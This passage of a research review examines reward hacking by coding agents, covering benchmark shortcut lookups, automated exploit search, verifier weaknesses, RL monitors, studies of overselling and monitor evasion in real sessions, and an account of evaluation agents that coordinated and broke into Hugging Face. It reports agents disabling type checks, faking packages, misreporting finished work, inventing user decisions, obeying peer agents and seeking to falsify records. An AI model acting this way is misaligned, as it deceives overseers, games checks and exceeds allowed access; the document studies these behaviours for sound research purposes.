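Blocking web access also removes documentation and discussions of similar errors, which programmers routinely consult. Deleting the repository's history also removes old changes that explain why the code looks as it does. A model could score lower without these sources even if it had never copied a fix.

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on the SWE-bench Multilingual tasks with the network open or closed, and with or without a rule that required an original solution. The rule prohibited using the project's later code, future Git commits or a remembered fix. Three AI judges read each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted a shortcut.

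| Instructions | Network | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Open | 61% to 90% | 81% to 90% |
| Standard | Closed | 59% to 91% | 71% to 77% |
| Shortcuts forbidden | Open | 10% to 14% | 73% to 77% |
| Shortcuts forbidden | Closed | 9% to 14% | 73% to 79% |

Under the standard instructions, closing the network lowered the models' scores by 9 to 13 points. With the rule in force, closing it lowered two models' scores by 0.3 points each, and the third scored 2 points higher. Honest use of the web therefore seems to have contributed very little on these tasks, and most of the drop under the standard instructions probably came from lost shortcuts. The rule may also have discouraged honest browsing, in which case the experiment would understate how much the web helps.

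The standard instructions neither allowed nor forbade looking up the fix, and an agent can't be expected to know that a public fix is off limits unless it is told. In real work, finding that someone has already solved the problem is often the best result. Most of these agents stopped looking up fixes once a rule clearly forbade it, unlike o3 in METR's test, which kept planning hacks when told not to cheat. The 9% to 14% of runs that broke the rule are much clearer cases of hacking than lookups under the standard instructions.

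Closing the network removed opportunities for shortcuts but barely changed how often the models attempted them. The same was true on DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of original tasks. Under the standard instructions, the judges found attempted shortcuts in 56% to 89% of runs, but a successful shortcut contributed to a pass in at most 7.7%. The gap between open and closed conditions can therefore be small even when models attempt shortcuts often.

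In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied only attempts to recover the fix, in an environment with no network and no trace of it. The 20 tasks came from large projects such as the Linux kernel, and nearly every model made such an attempt on some of them. Agents usually began with honest work and searched for the fix after getting stuck. They looked first in the project's history, then in Git's internal storage, and finally across the whole disk. Attempts were rare on easy problems, which supports the idea that difficulty drives hacking.

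Gui argues that models learned this habit from training environments that leaked the answer. The transcripts fit that explanation but can't establish it without evidence about the training. Unlike Ludwig and colleagues, Gui counts a fix that the model remembers from training as honest work, so their attempt rates can't be compared directly.

Agents sometimes respond to a closed loophole by finding another. When Dan and colleagues blocked the network, some agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake version of it outside the files they were supposed to submit. These runs passed in the agent's workspace but failed when the researchers applied the submitted changes to a clean copy. Without this second check, the closed condition may still contain hacks, which would make the gap between the open and closed conditions too small.

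### How common are exploits?

Benchmarks have other weaknesses besides published solutions. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for exploits. The agent works out how the benchmark is scored, checks the scoring for eight common types of flaw, and writes a program meant to score as highly as possible without doing any of the tasks. The program must use the benchmark's official entry point and may rely only on information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

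In May 2026, Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks for coding, web browsing, computer use and other work. It produced working exploits for all ten, and these earned nearly perfect scores on nine. BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The most damaging flaws often came from running the agent and the verifier in the same environment or trusting results that the agent could alter.

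In the exploit-rate formula, the chance that a task offers an opportunity is close to 1 on most of these benchmarks. That is weak evidence of how often models hack them, because BenchJack told its agent to look for exploits, and an ordinary agent might never examine the scoring code. But the agent was Claude Code, a commercial product, so the skill needed to find these exploits is already widely available.

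Weak tests also create opportunities for reward hacking. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that 28.5% of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that accepted an incorrect fix. Across 134 sets of results from leading models, pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on such tasks than on tasks with stronger tests that people had rated as equally hard. Some of the extra passes could be honest mistakes that the tests missed rather than reward hacking.

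Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the flaws. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The exploitable share fell by more than half on only four of the repaired benchmarks. These four already kept the agent and the verifier well separated, and three rounds of repairs brought the share below 10% on each. It reached zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though a stronger agent might find exploits that BenchJack missed.

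### Verifiers that fall behind

Repairs may need to continue for as long as models improve. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that any verifier only approximates what the user wants and that training teaches a model to exploit the difference, so no fixed verifier can stay reliable as the model gets stronger. The team calls hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation and cites "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" in support, but this claim is stronger than what that paper proves.

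The team's experiments show the problem on a smaller scale, even though it had already removed future commits from its training tasks and disabled the network where tasks didn't need it. Its model, Qwen-Turbo, searched the project history in 21% of runs. Those runs passed slightly less often than average, but this doesn't prove that the searches were useless, because the model may search the history mainly on hard tasks. In the 4% of runs where it retrieved material from the solution, it passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

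The Qwen team then added a monitor to RL. The monitor reads each run and reduces the reward when it finds signs of a lookup, and the team regularly reviews new runs for exploits that it should add. These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench after training:

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged for hacking | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Runs that passed and were flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
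| Runs that passed without a flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All runs that passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the bottom row would choose the model trained without the monitor. That model's pass rate could stay high during training while the share of passes without a flag fell sharply. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes a similar case. One of the company's models rose 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of RL, to about 64%. A reward hack had caused the jump, which did not appear on other benchmarks.

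The same monitor penalised and measured hacking, so Qwen-Turbo could have learned to hide its lookups. Total passes fell, which is some evidence against this, since successful hidden lookups would still have counted as passes.

These results show a model outgrowing a fixed verifier, but like other results from RL, they can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of the reward. The team's work on web pages is more direct evidence that the verifier matters. When judges scored pages from their code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. When the judge instead clicked through the page in a browser, code length stayed stable and the models did better on the test tasks.

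## Records of agents at work and the evidence on autonomy

In nearly all the experiments above, an agent works alone and a program or a model scores the result. In ordinary use, a person may also watch the agent, approve its commands or read its code. Without that person, reward hacking could become a bigger problem in two ways. The agent might attempt more hacks because it has wider permissions, more time or no reason to expect a review. Or it might attempt the same number, but nobody would be there to correct them.

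Records of real work can easily confuse the two. Suppose an agent attempts a hack in 10 of every 100 tasks. A developer who follows its work closely notices 8 of the hacks and has them fixed, while one who only glances at the results notices 2. The last row assumes that light supervision also doubles the number of attempts:

| Supervision | Attempts per 100 tasks | Complaints | Hacks left in the finished work |
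|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Light | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Light, with more attempts | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The finished work gets worse in both of the lightly supervised cases, so its quality can't show whether the agent's behaviour changed. Complaints fall in both cases, which would wrongly suggest that the agent hacks less when it has more autonomy. A researcher has to count hacking attempts to tell the cases apart.

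Supervision can also prevent attempts without making the agent less inclined to hack. In the ten-game Wordle runs by Roth and colleagues, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. A reviewer who stepped in after the first hack could have prevented most of the later ones.

### What developers complained about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions from developers who had made their logs public. About 12,200 sessions took place in code editors and about 8,300 on the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks.

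The study counted an episode as misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. GPT-5.4 extracted possible episodes from the logs, then checked each one and rejected 46% for lack of support. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

In 38% of the episodes, the agent violated an explicit constraint, for instance by turning a minimal database change into a full migration. In 23%, it misreported its own work, usually by claiming that something was finished or working before it was.

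Constraint violations made up a larger share of the episodes on the command line than in editors. Whether they were also more frequent depends on the unit:

| Constraint violations | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misalignment episodes | 32% | 49% |
| Per 100 sessions | 28 | 34 |
| Per 100 developer messages | 4.3 | 2.5 |

The last two rows are approximate because they combine several of the study's figures. Command-line sessions had a median of five messages, compared with three, so each session gave developers more occasions to object. A command-line agent probably also does more work after each message. A rate per step or per hour of agent work would be more useful here, but Tang and colleagues don't give one.

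The command-line and editor sessions differ in more than autonomy. Most command-line sessions used Claude Code, while the editor sessions used Cursor, GitHub Copilot or an agent that the logs didn't identify. The tasks also differed, and the command-line sessions came mostly from later months. When Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison within the one dataset that contained both kinds, violations still made up 45% of command-line episodes and 32% of editor episodes. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from combining two datasets, but this check doesn't remove the other differences. Tang and colleagues describe their results as differences between deployment settings, not as effects of the interface.

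There is better evidence that wider access makes an agent's mistakes more damaging, even if they are no more frequent. Among the 1,372 episodes that damaged a system, the damage reached external systems in 8% of command-line cases and 2% of editor cases. It affected the state of the project, for example by putting the wrong page on a live website, in 31% of command-line cases and 13% of editor cases. Tang and colleagues think this is because command-line agents more often deploy software and call outside services.

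From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of episodes. Both could still have become less frequent per message. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages and violations grew from 30% to 45% of episodes, violations would fall from 3 to about 2.3 per 100 messages.

The share of violations rose significantly within both kinds of session, but the share of inaccurate self-reports did not rise significantly in either kind alone. The growing number of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, may also explain some of the overall fall.

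### Can complaints measure unsupervised behaviour?

Developers complain only about what they notice. The user who asked the agent to fix `to_minutes` might see three passing tests, accept the lookup table and never try "3h". The log would then contain a reward hack and no complaint. Developers who fix the code themselves without comment leave no complaint either. As supervision gets lighter, a smaller share of hacks should therefore draw complaints, as in the invented example above.

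Even when developers are watching, the rate depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat, one of their two datasets, in which users pushed back in 41% of turns. Using their own stricter method, they found about 5 episodes per 100 developer messages on the command line.

They also report that in 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the developer had to push back, and that agents corrected themselves in only 3%. They conclude that developers' constant review keeps most mistakes from doing damage, and that this is unlikely to scale as agents work for longer in the background. The conclusion is plausible, but the 91% is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the study counts a mistake only if a developer objects and so misses those that agents fixed before anyone complained.

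### Reading transcripts for what developers missed

Researchers can use a judge model to look for misbehaviour that the developer never mentioned. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, used this approach on about 8,600 sessions. Around 5,000 came from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Tang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent.

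Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript for two behaviours. Overselling means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the work without the user's permission. Transluce called a case severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

| Sessions | Any monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
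|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour applies only to SWE-chat. Across all the sessions, the rate of severe cases was about 1.1% for each behaviour.

To improve the judge, Transluce spot-checked severe cases in a random sample of 100 runs, compared verdicts with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts, and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against severe verdicts. These steps should have reduced false alarms among the severe cases, but Transluce gives no error rate for the finished judge. The milder verdicts are less certain. In one, an agent listed a navigation link as "verified working" on a page it couldn't open. Transluce counts this as overselling but considers it a close call.

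The rates by model show no consistent link with capability. On SWE-chat, overselling ranged from 62% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to 17% with the much stronger Opus 4.7. Monitor evasion was also most common with Haiku, at 25%, but it was more common with Opus 4.6 (16%) than with Opus 4.5 (6%). Transluce warns against comparing models this way, because developers used them for different work. The samples for Haiku and Opus 4.7 were also small, with fewer than 50 sessions each.

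Transluce doesn't break the results down by session length, so the rates may partly reflect how many chances an agent had in each session to make a misleading claim.

The measure of monitor evasion is especially hard to use to study autonomy. A completely unsupervised session would score zero because it has no checks to evade. One developer accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because their instructions contained explicit review rules. Without that developer's cases, the severe rate on SWE-chat would be about 1%. Closely supervised agents could therefore appear to misbehave more only because they have more rules to break.

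Some monitor evasion is clearly reward hacking. In one session, instead of fixing type errors in the test files, an agent tampered with the verifier by turning off type checking in two whole directories "to quickly resolve the problem". Skipping a required code review is less clearly reward hacking, because it gets work accepted but may not raise any score.

Most overselling is further from reward hacking. An agent can genuinely try to do a task well and then exaggerate how well it went. If the user's approval is the score, an exaggerated report could count as an exploit, but an honest misunderstanding would not. So neither the severe rates nor the totals measure how often agents exploit their scoring.

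A checkpoint can fail even if no one removes it. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent was supposed to ask its user a series of questions before making a plan. The tool for asking them was broken, so the user never saw the questions and the agent got 16 empty answers. Each time, the agent inferred that the user had picked a specific option, and it wrote these invented choices into a file of decisions for other agents to follow. A count of scheduled checkpoints would have overstated how closely the user supervised the agent.

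Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes much more autonomous use, in which agents work for long periods on large, difficult tasks whose results are often hard to check. The post suggests that such use probably makes misbehaviour more common and more visible. But task difficulty, episode length, verifier quality and autonomy all differ from typical use at once, so we can't tell from this experience which of them matters.

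### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of hacking by unsupervised agents happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) both describe the attack, and OpenAI names reward hacking as one of the causes.

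OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym and intended them to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

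Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions online, though it also describes agents that continued the attack because of their beliefs about the scorer.

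OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents had obtained their answers. Many agents could have passed days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores. An exploit rate based only on successful hacks would therefore exclude the attack.

METR based its conclusions about motive on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. METR can't rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

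### The human checks that were missing

OpenAI monitored the reasoning of agents in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. No one had to approve an agent's actions before it took them. People did see warning signs, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
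| June 27 | Staff investigated an alert and traced it to an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had compromised an internal service and took it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems and began the investigation that uncovered the attack |

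Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The June 27 alert is particularly relevant to autonomy because staff reviewed what the agents were doing and let them continue. Review helps only if the reviewer recognises the problem and is willing to stop the work.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

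Some agents treated messages from other agents as approval. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others decided the attack was unethical and refused to take part. The hesitation suggests that the agent's willingness to act depended partly on whether it thought it had permission. If so, human approval might affect what agents attempt as well as what they get away with, but this is one anecdote.

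### Why the incident can't separate the causes

The attack combined nearly every condition that might increase hacking. The agents were highly capable, and many of their tasks were impossible. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The agents could encourage one another, and nobody was approving their actions. OpenAI found that the main model's training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour, and that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

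Without a comparison group, we can't know what would have happened with a weaker model, shorter runs or a person approving each action. Comparing the agents in the incident can help assess only some of the other causes.

Task difficulty seems to have mattered a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that an OpenAI model had solved. This fits the evidence that models hack more when honest attempts fail.

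Participation in the message exchange also rose with reasoning effort. OpenAI set the effort levels, so this is better evidence than sorting runs by how long they lasted. But agents that worked longer also had more chances to come across the messages.

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face also influenced one another, so for questions about autonomy the incident is closer to a single observation than to 700 independent ones. METR identified 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. If the first few agents had failed to find a way in, perhaps none of the others would have tried.

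### Experiments that vary oversight

The incident can't settle the question, but an experiment could, by varying human approvals or checkpoints while keeping the model and task the same. Few published studies seem to have done this, and none of the studies described so far did.

OpenAI came closest with a test, built after the incident, of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model used the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial coding product. The setting can therefore greatly change what a model does. But the product's prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, and the harness changed at the same time. Neither change required a person to approve actions, so the result provides little evidence about human oversight.

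OpenAI also tested an automatic reviewer on transcripts from the incident. The reviewer is a second model that examines commands needing special permissions and either blocks them or asks the user for confirmation. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is evidence that review can stop hacks from succeeding. The test can't show whether agents would attempt fewer hacks if they knew about the reviewer, because the agents in the transcripts had already acted.

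Agents might also try to deceive a reviewer. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset were interested in falsifying the record of their own actions. In every case METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. If agents treated an automatic reviewer as another scorer, some might start to disguise their hacks, and the reviewer could catch fewer even as attempts rose.

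Other experiments changed how easily an agent could give up when it got stuck. Some models hacked less when they could flag a human in ImpossibleBench or end the session in tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, while Cursor saw more hacking attempts when it told a model to keep working. How easily an agent can give up is different from how often someone reviews its work, since an agent that is free to stop at any time could still work for days without anyone checking it.

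## How length, verifier quality and autonomy can be separated

Companies rarely change only one thing when they give an agent bigger jobs. When an agent fixes a small bug in well-tested code, an engineer might read every change. For a two-month database migration, the company would probably pick its strongest model, let it run overnight and rely on tests that cover a fraction of the system. If agents hack in 2% of the bug fixes and 20% of the migrations, the longer work, its difficulty, the weaker tests, the lack of supervision and the model could each explain the gap.

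Statistical adjustment helps only if the records contain varied combinations of length, verifier quality and autonomy. If people rarely supervise long tasks closely, there is little to compare the unsupervised ones with. Even where the combinations exist, people choose them for reasons that may affect the rate of reward hacking. For example, an engineer may be watching an agent closely because it cheated the day before.

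In an experiment, the researcher decides what changes. Most of the main studies still changed something else along with the factor of interest:

| Study | What it varied | What it held fixed | What changed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of o3 | Set of tasks | Model | Difficulty, harness, access to the scoring code, detection method |
| ImpossibleBench | Model | Tasks, verifier | Developer's training, exploit skill |
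| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | RL training | Architecture, tasks | Honest skill, exploit skill, other late training |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, chains | Number of tasks in a row | Model, harness | Whether the agent could check its own work |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hard versions | Difficulty | Model, main exploits | Tool calls, hidden checks, decoys |
| Roth and colleagues | Difficulty of games | Model, exploits | Number of turns |
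| *SpecBench* | Size of program | Type of test | Difficulty, language, tests per line of code |
| Cursor's study | Access to published fixes | Model, tasks | Access to documentation and old code changes |
| Tang and colleagues | Editor or command line | Way of finding complaints | Tasks, models, session length |

The games that Roth and colleagues used happen to separate difficulty from length a little. Cutting the guesses in Wordle from six to two makes the game harder but shorter, while going from three disks to seven in Tower of Hanoi makes it harder and raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. Hacking generally rose with difficulty across the games, so game length probably doesn't fully explain the increase. However, looking through files didn't count as a turn, so the harder Wordle runs may not have been shorter overall.

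### Eight versions of the same task

A crossed experiment would give one model the same tasks under all eight combinations of episode length (short or long), verifier (weak or strong) and oversight (frequent checkpoints or none). Comparing the four long conditions with the four short ones gives the effect of length, with the other two factors balanced. The experiment can also show whether length matters more when the verifier is weak, which a series of one-factor experiments would miss.

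A researcher can lengthen a task without making it harder by adding easy steps. Suppose the agent can repair `to_minutes` in about 20 steps. In the long version, it first spends 180 steps renaming variables in other files by a simple rule, and then does the same repair. If the renaming offers nothing to exploit, the long version adds no chances to hack, so a higher rate there would be evidence that something about a long episode makes the model more prone to hack. The researcher could also measure the effect of extra chances by putting a similar exploit in every part of the work.

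The long version also fills the model's context (the text it can see as it works) with 180 steps of history. A third version could start the agent at the repair with a record of the renaming already in its context. If hacking rises as much in this version as in the long one, the amount of text is probably the cause.

In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*'s chains of tasks, the first task that agents couldn't check for themselves generally came fifth, which is also the chain length at which hacking jumped. To separate the two, a researcher could build chains of six tasks and put the uncheckable one second, fourth or sixth. If hacking jumps wherever that task is placed, length isn't the cause. Small tasks such as validating dates would be the easiest to reorder, because each depends less on the ones before it.

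To vary only the quality of the verifier, the agent should see the same three tests in both versions. In the weak version, those tests decide the score and the agent can edit them. In the strong version, the score also depends on many held-out tests on a separate machine. The instructions mention these tests because a model that is no longer being trained can't respond to a better verifier unless it knows about it. The tests themselves stay hidden because showing them would also tell the agent more about what to build, as happened when Weco AI added visible tests in *SpecBench*.

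The strong verifier needs its own checks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that models told to look for hacks found them in 22% of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. One task was open to separate attacks with fake packages, fake processes and fake programs. The paper also warns that a repaired verifier may reject legitimate solutions. In a crossed experiment, such rejections would make the task harder to do honestly and could themselves cause hacking.

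The weak verifier should pass bad work, not just make random mistakes. In the 15 training runs of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models exploited a verifier that was too lenient. When the verifier made random errors, the trained models were better than their scores suggested.

Checkpoints are the hardest factor to vary on their own, because a reviewer also interrupts the agent, may give it hints, and may stop the run before a later hack can happen. An experiment could isolate the effect of expecting a review by having a person read the work every ten steps and reply only "continue". Agents without checkpoints would get the same reply automatically and know that nobody was reading.

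The outcome should be whether a run contains at least one attempted hack. The researcher can then end each run at the first attempt, before the agent learns that the reviewer lets hacks through. The researcher also has to choose whether to keep the number of reviews or the spacing between them the same across run lengths. With a review every ten steps, for example, a short run might get 2 reviews and a long one 20.

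### Invented results

Suppose the experiment gave these rates, which are invented:

| Verifier | Checkpoints | Short runs with a hack | Long runs with a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Frequent | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Strong | None | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Weak | Frequent | 5.8% | 19.7% |
| Weak | None | 8.4% | 26.9% |

The long cells average 14.1% and the short ones 4.8%, so the main effect of length is 9.3 percentage points. That figure averages two very different effects, since longer runs add about 2 points with the strong verifier and about 16 with the weak one. When the effect of one factor depends on another like this, it is called an interaction. A company with these results could give its agent longer tasks at little extra risk if it improved its verifier first.

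Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Removing the checkpoints raises the hack rate by 1 percentage point in short runs with the strong verifier and by 7 points in long runs with the weak one. But it multiplies the odds of a hack (the chance of a hack divided by the chance of no hack) by 1.5 for every combination of run length and verifier.

Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds. Let *L* be 1 for long runs, *W* be 1 for the weak verifier and *N* be 1 for no checkpoints, with each 0 otherwise. If *p* is the chance that a run contains a hack, the regression is

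log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = b₀ + b₁L + b₂W + b₃N + b₄LW + b₅LN + b₆WN + b₇LWN

The invented rates give b₀ = −3.89, b₁ = 0.69, b₂ = 1.10, b₃ = 0.41 and b₄ = 0.69, and the remaining three coefficients are zero. For a long run with the weak verifier and no checkpoints, the coefficients add up to log-odds of −1.00, or a reward hacking rate of 26.9%.

A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds. Long runs therefore have twice the odds of a hack that short runs have when the verifier is strong (b₁), and b₄ doubles that ratio to four when the verifier is weak. b₁ is not the main effect of length, because it applies only with a strong verifier and frequent checkpoints.

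Models hack some tasks more often than others, so the regression should also include a separate baseline hacking rate for each task. Every task should appear in all eight cells. Otherwise, a higher hacking rate caused by a few tasks in the long-episode cells could be mistaken for an effect of length.

### How many runs it takes

Exploit rates are often low, which makes differences hard to detect. To tell a rate *p*₁ from a rate *p*₂, each condition needs roughly

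n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no real difference, the test would still find one 1 time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Telling a 2% hacking rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 runs per condition. By comparison, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* ran five chains of each length per model.

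In a crossed experiment, every run helps estimate all three main effects. With 285 runs in each cell, there would be 1,140 long runs and 1,140 short ones, or 2,280 in all. Detecting an interaction of only 2 points would take about four times as many runs, because an interaction compares differences between smaller groups. The invented interaction is much larger, but the regression would still need about 5,500 runs to detect it reliably because the strong-verifier cells contain so few hacks.

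Short tasks make experiments with thousands of runs affordable. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, one batch of 240 runs on small Python tasks cost $20.56. At that rate, 2,280 runs would cost about $200. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, all on impossible programming problems.

Long runs are expensive. Thaman puts the cost of an episode with leading models at $5 to $50, so 2,280 runs would cost $11,400 to $114,000 per model. A single run in SWE-Marathon can cost hundreds of dollars.

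Experiments need fewer runs if they use more tempting exploits, which make hacking more common. Distinguishing a 20% hacking rate from a 40% rate takes only about 80 runs per condition. But a factor that matters when hacking is common may have a smaller or different effect on ordinary tasks where hacking is rare.

### The closest existing experiments

No published study seems to cross even two of the three factors. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes both chains of tasks and a more secure environment, but Thaman doesn't report how hacking varied with chain length in the secure version. A few studies from late 2026 do cross announced oversight with another variable.

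*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* tested three levels of pressure, each with and without a notice that a human auditor would review every file change after the task. The levels were no pressure, a statement that earlier attempts had failed, and a threat of shutdown. Five models each attempted 20 impossible coding tasks once in each of the six combinations, for 600 runs.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), a follow-up that used the same tasks, reports that the notice had only weak effects on cheating. Repeated failure was the only pressure that raised cheating, and the agents had only read about those failures in the prompt. A model can therefore become more likely to hack without going through a long episode.

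The follow-up put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three, with a scripted teammate. Agents cheated in 66.2% of cases when the teammate said it had cheated, 62.9% when it was silent and 55.7% when it said it had reported the faulty test. Half the teams were also told that a human auditor would read their chat. Agents were told not to discuss their tasks in the chat, but such discussion doubled when they expected an auditor.

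*Truthgate* (2026) found that one-sentence notices had a much stronger effect than the auditor notice did. Each of the four it tested cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheating on impossible tasks by 64% to 95%, with no measurable drop in honest passes. The remaining cheating did not move to a channel that the researchers described as unrecorded. The difference from the auditor notice could come from the wording or the models, so a crossed experiment should try several notices.

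None of these experiments had real checkpoints, where a person approves each stage of the work. They tested how agents behave when they expect someone to read their work, which is only part of what such approval adds.

### Adding capability

Running the eight cells with several models adds capability as a variable. The regression then needs a term for capability, measured by each model's honest success on separate tasks without exploits. Interaction terms can show whether capability changes the effects of length, verifier quality and checkpoints.

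The sample size for estimating the effect of capability is the number of models. Even with thousands of runs per condition, 12 models provide only 12 values of capability, and their developers will have used different training to discourage hacking. Saved versions from a single training run would be easier to compare, although RL can change a model's propensity to hack as well as its skill.

Models that always or never cheat reveal little about what affects cheating, and they dilute pooled results. In the earlier experiments by Ozer's group, two models never cheated and one always did. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of only about 1.16 for the effect of a cheating teammate, but Ozer and colleagues report 1.96. The difference probably arises because their analysis compares agents within each model, and the teammate affected only models whose cheating rates weren't already near 0% or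 100%. A pilot could identify tasks on which most models hack sometimes but not always.

### What can still mislead

Adding steps, even easy ones, may make the main task harder if the agent loses track of what it is doing. In SWE-Marathon, one agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Desai and colleagues also found that none of 71 scored runs passed when the Terminus 2 harness had summarised the earlier context, compared with 8.9% of runs without a summary. The summarised runs may have been the harder ones, however. To check whether length adds difficulty, a crossed experiment should include versions with no exploit. If honest success is lower in the long version, the apparent effect of length is partly an effect of difficulty.

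Tokens are a poor measure of episode length. In SWE-Marathon, the models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest was earlier material that the harness resent with each call. A harness that resends more would make an episode look longer even if the agent took the same number of steps.

Counting only whether a run contains a hack can also hide how many exploits it contains. The 314 runs with hacking in *BenchShield* contained 419 separate exploits, and 80 of the runs had more than one. But counting every exploit is also a problem, because a model that has found an exploit can easily use it again. It is better to record the step of the first attempt and fit the regression to individual steps up to that point, with the step number as an extra factor. If the chance of a first hack is the same throughout the episode, the coefficient on the step number should be close to zero.

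Undetected hacks can reverse a result. Suppose the true rate is 10% in both short and long runs, but a monitor catches 90% of the hacks in short transcripts and 60% in long ones. The measured rates would be 9% and 6%, and long episodes would appear to reduce hacking. Planted exploits that software can detect, like those of Roth and colleagues, reduce this risk because detection doesn't depend on the length of the transcript.

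Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated might provide a second check. In *Truthgate*, the three Claude models disclosed every cheat when asked, but almost none unprompted. Asking may not work with other models, since o3 sometimes told METR that its hacks were what the user wanted.

### Long episodes in training

The eight cells would show how a finished model responds to longer tasks, but not whether training on long episodes makes a model hack more, even on short tasks. To find out, a developer could train copies of one model on short or long episodes, with a weak or strong verifier, then test every copy on both short and long tasks.

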